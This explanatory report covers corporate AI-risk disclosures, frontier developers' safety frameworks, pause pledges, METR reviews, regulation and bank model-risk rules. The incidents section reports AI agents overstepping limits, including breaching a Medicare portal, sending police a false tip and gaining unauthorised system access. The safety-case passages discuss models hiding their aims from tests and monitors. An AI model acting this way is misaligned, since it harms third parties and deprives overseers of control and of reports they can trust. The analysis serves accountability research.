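The largest companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, which implies about 0.9 for the rest of the top 1,000. Among the top 100, companies in the information sector, such as software and telecommunications firms, averaged 7.1. Financial companies averaged 2.9, and a broad group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing averaged 0.6. Berkshire Hathaway and McDonald's acknowledged no risks, although the researchers classed both as companies that use AI.

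### What companies acknowledge

Five risks made up more than half of the acknowledgements among the top 100 (156 of 292). The table lists those five, then five that companies mentioned less often. The last column gives experts' estimates of how likely each risk is to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Top 1,000 (estimate) | Experts' likelihood of severe harm |
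|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive or help make weapons, for example) | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against its designers' or users' goals) | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
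| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralisation (control of AI concentrating power) | 0% | 0.0% | 50% |

Some of these labels make companies sound more worried about society than they are. Many of the entries under "weapons and cyberattacks" concern hackers who might use AI against the company itself. PepsiCo, for instance, warned investors that AI could help attackers create new malware. Under "devaluation of human creativity", Disney and Apple wrote about copyright. These risks are real, but they mostly threaten the companies' own businesses.

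Statements about discrimination vary just as much. The chipmaker Nvidia told investors that AI products might "reflect unintended bias". SAP, which makes business software, described almost exactly the CV case, in which a system trained on past hiring decisions repeats the prejudices in them. In its code of ethics, L'Oréal discussed a tool that recommends skincare products but works less well on some skin tones, and instructed staff not to market a tool that doesn't serve all consumers. All three statements count equally as acknowledgements, although only L'Oréal's includes an instruction for employees.

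### Do companies and experts worry about the same things?

The experts' estimates come from a companion study in which 272 AI risk specialists rated the same risks over three rounds. The specialists also judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk and how much responsibility different kinds of company had for dealing with it.

Saeri and colleagues first compared experts' ranking of the risks by severity with a ranking by how many companies acknowledged each one. Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is wide because the comparison covers only 23 risks (the researchers left out the welfare of AI systems because of problems with the data). The relationship could be weakly positive or moderately negative, but companies clearly don't follow the experts' ranking closely. Experts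 gave discrimination and misalignment almost the same chance of causing severe harm, yet 41 of the top 100 companies acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

This is a harsh test for most companies. A soft drink maker, for example, can do little about power centralisation and has no obvious reason to discuss it in an annual report, even though it may be a serious threat to the world. The experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk allow a fairer comparison. Among the top 100, each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. But even where experts rated a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, companies did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

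The relationship between a sector's vulnerability and the number of risks its companies acknowledge may partly reflect how much technology companies write about AI. Experts rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and its companies also acknowledged the most risks. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 23 risks, but its companies acknowledged no more risks than those in computer and electronics manufacturing, which experts considered only moderately vulnerable to most of the risks.

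Companies were apparently no more likely to mention a risk when experts held them more responsible for it. Experts held companies that use AI highly responsible for risks that arise when several AI agents interact, but only one of the 96 such companies in the top 100 mentioned these risks. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose models, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, although experts held them slightly more responsible for misalignment.

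The two developers that acknowledged misalignment were Google and IBM. With only 13 developers in the sample, one more acknowledgement would have raised the figure by almost eight points. The researchers excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, where a developer might discuss a model's tendency to misbehave. They also covered only listed companies, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 15% therefore describes the corporate documents of large listed technology firms, and is limited evidence of what frontier developers disclose in their own safety reports.

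### Remedies without a stated risk

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation, an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of an AI risk. Sixty-eight acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three companies reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of those risks.

Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each mitigation with the risk it was meant to address, but companies almost never gave enough detail. For example, an employer might write that "people oversee our AI systems" without saying whether those people check for unfair rankings, factual errors or leaks of personal data. A recruiter looking for one of these might miss the others, so a reader can't judge whether a control is adequate without knowing which risk it is meant to address.

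The researchers' method was also partly responsible. They sorted the mitigations with a draft classification that they later revised heavily, and its categories were hard to tell apart. Coders agreed fairly well on whether a passage described any mitigation but poorly on which one, where kappa between two coders ranged from 0.24 to 0.42. A better classification might have preserved some of the links.

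When they choose to, companies can show whether a control reduced a risk. Microsoft reported testing whether one of its models would infer sensitive characteristics, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices. The model did so in 27% of test prompts, and in 0.4% after Microsoft added an instruction not to. An outsider can see the risk, the control and the result, and can ask whether 0.4% is low enough. A vendor of CV-screening software could do the same by publishing its tool's shortlisting rates before and after it stopped the tool from penalising career breaks.

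The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began with the G7 countries, released a more structured reporting form in May 2026. According to Saeri and colleagues, a company could still complete the form without naming any AI risk it faces.

### AI in annual filings

Annual reports alone cover fewer subjects, but researchers can follow them over many years. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 US public companies. Each year, these companies must submit a form called a 10-K to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities markets regulator, in which they describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares. The proportion of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

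By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some may see a risk in other people's AI. Companies may also warn about AI out of legal caution, since the SEC has fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI, and shareholders have sued others for saying too little about its risks.

The researchers also read 444 sentences about risk from 50 companies' filings. The companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, followed by competition. They mentioned cyberattacks, privacy and bias less often, and the sample contained nothing on job losses or AI's environmental harms. Large technology companies tended to attribute harm to others. Meta, for example, wrote that it might not have "insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI. That may well be true, since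 companies can see little of their supply chains, but it also draws attention away from what Meta itself builds.

Many of the statements were vague, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had no systematic way to measure this. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) developed one for 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies, using a language model to label each statement about AI risk as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A moderate statement names a particular area of risk, such as regulation. A substantive one explains how the harm could happen and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

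Between 2020 and 2025, the share of UK reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%. In 2025, only 4.3% of all reports earned a substantive rating for their statements on AI risk. That is about one in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk, a proportion that has hardly changed since 2023.

The 4.3% figure is a little harsh, because each report received the rating that most of its passages had. A report with one excellent passage and three vague ones would count as moderate. The ratings also depend on fine distinctions, and only one person checked the model's work. Still, most of the statements (78.5%) were moderate, so the typical company did more than copy a stock sentence, but it only named a problem.

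How often reports mentioned AI risk varied widely by company size and market. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London Stock Exchange, mentioned it. Only 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, did so, although 30% described using AI. AIM companies face lighter governance rules and have fewer staff to write reports. A small listed firm that sells CV software could therefore describe its product at length to investors without mentioning that the software might be unfair.

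Growth in how much companies write about AI can also obscure how little of it describes actual use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined filings from companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between 2017 and 2025. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the number describing AI in actual use rose only 3.3-fold. The share of AI passages describing actual use therefore fell from about 26% to about 13.5%, and readers had to get through far more general discussion to find them.

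### Why the headline figures differ

Estimates of the share of companies that disclose AI risks range from 38% to 72%. The highest comes from The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, which covers the S&P 500.

| Source | Companies | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | 72% | Flagging AI as a material risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | World's 100 largest | 68% | Acknowledging any of 24 risks |
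| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | US public companies | 43% | Mentioning AI in the risk section |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies (share of reports) | 41% | Attributing a possible harm or loss to AI |
| Saeri and colleagues | World's 1,000 largest | 38% | Acknowledging any of 24 risks |

The largest companies disclose the most, and US law requires filings to include a section on risks. The studies also define AI risk differently. The 24 risks in the MIT list don't include ordinary commercial worries, so a company that warned only about losing customers to a rival with better AI would probably be counted as having "acknowledged no AI risk" in the study by Saeri and colleagues, but not in the studies of filings.

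Accounts of similar filings can seem to conflict when they categorize risks differently. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a 'material risk'* (Vien, 2025) reported that threats to reputation worried companies most, but it counted privacy, bias and competition as reputational risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put those risks in other categories and found fewer sentences about reputation than about any other kind of risk.

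### What silence proves

A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it publicly. The employer in the CV case could test its tool every month and keep the results private, perhaps because its lawyers fear that a rejected applicant would use them in court. The employer may also have no duty to mention the tool. US filings only have to cover risks that matter to the company or its investors, and one woman's lost chance of a job is unlikely to affect a large employer's share price.

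Most large companies tell pollsters that they have AI policies, but far fewer describe their governance in public. *Responsible AI in practice*, by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covered 2,972 companies. Only 43.7% publicly communicated an AI strategy, 40% reported that a board or committee oversaw AI, and 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems.

Companies disclose especially little about harm that AI has already caused. Jaworski and Sutton searched the 9,821 UK reports for past incidents caused by AI. Their model flagged passages in seven reports, and when they checked these by hand, only four described a real incident. Yet 36% of the large US companies in EY's September 2026 survey reported an AI incident with material negative effects. British companies are unlikely to be that much more careful, so annual reports are a poor source of information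 on AI failures.

Disclosing an AI risk does not prove that a company manages it well. A lawyer can add a paragraph on algorithmic bias to an annual report without speaking to anyone who runs the company's hiring tool. Such symbolic compliance could even protect the company, which could later point out that it had warned its investors.

Merely acknowledging an AI risk in public reveals little about how well a company manages it. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies manage their AI risks well, and 24 of those 30 acknowledge a risk in public. Of the 70 that manage them badly, 42 also acknowledge one. That makes 66 companies, about the same share as among the world's 100 largest. An investor who picks one of the 66 at random has a 36% chance of finding a well-managed company (24 out of 66), barely better than the 30% chance when picking from all 100. Among the 34 silent companies, the chance is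 18%. Silence is a reason to ask questions, although six of those 34 companies manage their risks well.

Specific disclosures can be far more informative because they are harder to produce without doing the work they describe. Suppose six of the 30 well-managed companies publish a test result along with the control it led to, but only one of the other 70 does. A company that publishes such a result has an 86% chance of being well managed. For a company that doesn't, the chance is 26%, slightly below the 30% for all companies, so not publishing one is only weak evidence of poor management.

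Jaworski and Sutton suggest four possible reasons for vague disclosures. Annual reports may encourage cautious language, boards may not yet have anything specific to report, companies may mention AI mainly to reassure regulators and investors, or precise statements may expose companies to lawsuits. A board with nothing specific to report needs better information from its staff, while a board that fears lawsuits may already have the information and keep it private. The published text looks the same in both cases, so someone would have to compare it with the company's test records to tell which is true. A regulator can demand those records, but a job applicant usually can't.

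## How do the developers of the most capable models manage risk?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish much more about AI risk than most listed companies do. Their documents also cover different dangers, such as models that could escape their developers' control or help someone kill large numbers of people. Because these companies state in advance what they will do, outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did, and had several chances to do so in 2026.

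### Thresholds set in advance

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with severe risks from its models. The company names the dangerous capabilities a model might acquire, sets a threshold for each one, and states what it will do when a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

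OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The older, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has thresholds called "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The process runs roughly as follows:

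1. **Identify.** OpenAI works out how a model could cause severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It currently considers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. **Test.** Before release, it runs evaluations with scores fixed in advance. A high enough score means the model may have moved up a risk tier.
3. **Judge.** It weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.
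4. **Act.** It adds safeguards, and holds the model back if the remaining risk is still too high.
5. **Record.** It writes down why it accepted the risk and what could make that reasoning out of date.

For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest of three tiers gives about as much help as public sources do. A model in the highest tier could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human involvement.

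This is the ordinary risk management cycle with the addition of a test result that the company chose beforehand, which the employer in the CV case lacked. But the result alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". A low score can help to rule out a dangerous capability, while a high one only shows that the model might have it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This rule is cautious, but it also means that an outsider who saw every score still couldn't work out what the company would decide. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

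The frameworks also leave out most of the harms that ordinary companies worry about. One woman's lost job is far less severe than 50 deaths, so the developer of the model behind the CV tool could follow its frontier framework perfectly and never check how the model treats career breaks.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Leaders responsible for revenue can therefore overrule the staff who assess the risk, but they must answer to the committee. For EU purposes, they answer to the board of an Irish subsidiary.

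Seven outside experts reviewed these arrangements for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes twice a year. The resulting recommendations include removing OpenAI leaders' power to override the advisory group. The index found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a release decision.

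Anthropic has a more unusual forum, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune (October 2026) reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." that the trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock. Anthropic states that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewer. The trust can therefore demand an account, approve who examines it and replace directors, which is most of what Bovens requires of a forum. Outsiders would learn more about the trust's strength from a disagreement between the trustees and management than from its formal powers.

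### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had made the firmest commitment of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would need, and included a commitment to pause development. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review.

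The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The essay says people had wrongly come to think that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and blames the company for the misunderstanding. It also says some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. A reasonable argument for the rewrite is that if rivals would carry on regardless, a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may not make anyone safer.

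A promise that the company can withdraw once it becomes hard to keep does little for accountability, though, because the forum then has nothing to hold the company to. Anthropic retreated from its pledge, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries stop together. They have not defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide that it was over.

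*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the dropped commitment among nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and support for state regulation.

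The companies' conduct then moved in the opposite direction from their promises. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. Companies can evidently pause without a written commitment to do so, but a commitment may still matter in a harder case, when stopping would mean losing more than a few weeks.

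### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Frontier developers are also starting to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, as is already the practice in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers did not foresee.

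Anthropic's risk reports come close to the format. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against people's goals) from "very low" to "low". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about it rests on eight numbered claims, which fall into four groups:

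| Line of argument | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| The models couldn't do it | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| The models wouldn't try | Known misalignment should do little harm, and severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely or should do little harm |
| Someone would prevent the worst | Controls are likely, or in one case "somewhat likely", to mitigate catastrophic harm |
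| The argument covers the right dangers | The company has considered enough threats, and the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low |

The layout lets a reader see which claim the conclusion most depends on. If the first three lines of argument had a 10%, 10% and 40% chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail together only 0.4% of the time. But they may not be independent, because a model that was good at hiding its aims could mislead both the tests of its intentions and the staff who monitor it. The true figure could therefore be many times higher.

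### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

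That last doubt is serious. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a company's methods give reassuring results for 855 of the 900 safe models but also for 70 of the 100 dangerous ones. A model with a reassuring result would then have a 7.6% chance of being dangerous (70 of 925), only slightly below the 10% chance before testing. If the methods missed only 10 dangerous models, that chance would be about 1.2%.

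METR's agreement also rests on what models can't do, and that reason will weaken as frontier developers succeed in making their models more capable. The argument would then have to depend on the safeguards and the alignment training, which METR found less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the published report would conclude. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

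METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up AI research, which could leave less time to notice problems between one model and the next. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

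The disagreement was over differences that were small compared with the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of METR's team judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. A threshold is a poor trigger for action when the best available measurement can't show which side of it a model is on.

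Readers can't easily check any of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it would harm safety as well as Anthropic. But the public can still see little of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

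*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a forum in the full sense. METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and share a research centre with some of their employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and METR has none. However, METR has repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and bad publicity counts as a consequence in Bovens's account. METR's influence also extends beyond Anthropic, since Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as well.

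### Decisions that changed

The surveys of ordinary companies contain hardly any examples of a review that stopped a launch, but OpenAI provided several in three months. In August 2026 it paused some of its training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

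In a longer stop soon afterwards, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, Reuters (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

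OpenAI then changed its process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

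The shelved model is the best evidence that a risk process can constrain a company, because a test before release stopped a product that the company had planned to sell. The pauses are more ambiguous, because both followed incidents and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. By then, OpenAI was also working partly outside its own Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That is a fair reason to rewrite a framework, but it also suggests that the judgment of senior staff determined what happened in the autumn more than the written thresholds did.

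All of this comes from one company's account of itself, except for what journalists uncovered. Outsiders can see that a model wasn't released, but not how many others were released after nearly failing the same tests.

### How quickly incidents come to light

A framework is of little use if the company doesn't know what its models have done. Three cases from 2026 illustrate how long an incident can take to come to light.

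| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | The government heard in September |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later |
| An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test | January | Anthropic found it in August |

Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026). In Philadelphia, the false tip from Anthropic's Claude was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" ("After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", Fortune, October 2026).

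Reporting deadlines address companies that know about an incident and wait to disclose it, but detecting incidents sooner requires better monitoring. The January case was a failure of detection, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company eventually found it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff realised that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

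Preparing records for an outside reviewer thus helped the company uncover an incident. The final search was thorough but took place seven months after the incident. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report similarly disclosed a gap in one safeguard that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (Fortune, October 2026). Ranking companies by such counts would be a mistake, because a developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

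### What California and the EU now require

Until recently a frontier developer could ignore its own framework without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

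Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The definition is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A breach of a health portal that hurt nobody might not qualify, and the Australian government would not have learned about it from a report to California.

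The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models are binding, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of these models. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

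Whether anyone checks that a company follows its framework depends on the jurisdiction. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so California's attorney general would usually need a whistleblower, a journalist or an obvious contradiction to know that a company had broken its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the EU, the AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines on the same scale as those for high-risk systems. It can read evidence that the public can't, which is important when the most informative parts of a risk report are blacked out.

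Making companies' promises enforceable also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and in it the company says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin complains that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei again cited flexibility. If the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, regulators will also have to look at what those frameworks omit.

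Some companies want more oversight than the law now requires. OpenAI has backed mandatory national rules and California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. It will be easier to judge how committed OpenAI is to such oversight once an auditor has the power to delay one of its releases.

### Scores from outside

Researchers have tried to assess frontier developers from public evidence in three main ways. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies could point to evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023. The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment.

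| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | 100 indicators of what each of 13 companies discloses about its main model and how it built it | Average of 40, down from 58 in 2024 |
| Voluntary commitments | A scoring guide for eight promises, applied to public evidence from 16 companies | Average of just over half the points; OpenAI highest at 83% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Seven experts grade nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators | From C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

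The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition had new and harder questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM's score of 95 shows that openness is possible, though xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On the White House commitments, companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. As with annual reports, though, a company's failure to disclose its security measures doesn't prove that they were poor.

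The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Experts each graded the companies in six domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. On the US grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and the average for all nine was about 1.3, or D+. Every company did badly on plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

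The grades depend partly on military use of AI, privacy, whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey, so a company could improve its grade without testing its models any better. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how far its members disagreed. Still, the index covers the same things a regulator would want, and its main criticisms of the frameworks (few measurable thresholds, too little independent auditing, unclear authority to decide) are specific enough for a company to answer.

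### Evidence that the practices work

None of these scores shows whether a company with a better framework causes less harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, but finds only limited evidence on how well such practices reduce risk in the real world.

Part of the difficulty is that these harms are rare. Suppose developers release 50 models under their frameworks without a catastrophe. By a common statistical rule, they could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 3/50, or 6%, per release, a level of risk that would be intolerable for an aircraft. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the previous 50, but frontier developers are trying to make each new model more capable.

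Tests before release could fill the gap if researchers trusted them. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Near misses are a more promising source of evidence because they are frequent enough to measure. If developers reported how many incidents their agents caused per million hours of use, and how many days each went unnoticed, researchers could compare companies with different safeguards and see whose incidents became rarer.

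## What has turned accountability rules into working practice?

Frontier safety frameworks are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm, but other accountability rules have been around longer. US banking supervisors issued detailed guidance on statistical models in 2011, and banks came to treat much of what it recommended as normal practice. New York City began requiring bias audits of some hiring tools in 2023, but few of the employers in the main study published an audit, and nobody could tell how many of the rest had broken the law.

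### Model inspections in banks

Banks used statistical models to approve loans, price investments and estimate losses long before chatbots existed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 and issued jointly with the OCC, dealt with the danger that a model would be wrong or that staff would misuse it. A bank with a lending model was supposed to do roughly the following:

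1. **List it.** The bank keeps an inventory of models that are in use, in development or recently retired.
2. **Validate it.** People who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the outcome, examine its design and data. Purchased models get the same treatment.
3. **Watch it.** The bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, and reviews the model at least once a year.
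4. **Audit the process.** Internal auditors check whether all of this works, and the board makes sure that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Supervisors then used the same document to assess the bank.

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on those critics' incentives, competence and influence. Practitioners in other industries often complain that they lack all three, because they earn bonuses for obtaining certificates, few of them understand the fairness metrics, and senior colleagues overrule them.

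Bank validators can also compare a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default, about 40 should. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number will usually be between 28 and 52. If 62 default, the validator has good grounds to demand a correction without having to settle what a trustworthy model is. But the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, just as the employer in the CV case never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job.

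There are some signs that banks adopted these routines. In 2026, the supervisors, who inspect many banks, described model inventories as "common industry practice". In 2025, the OCC had to explain that the guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had treated annual validation as a requirement.

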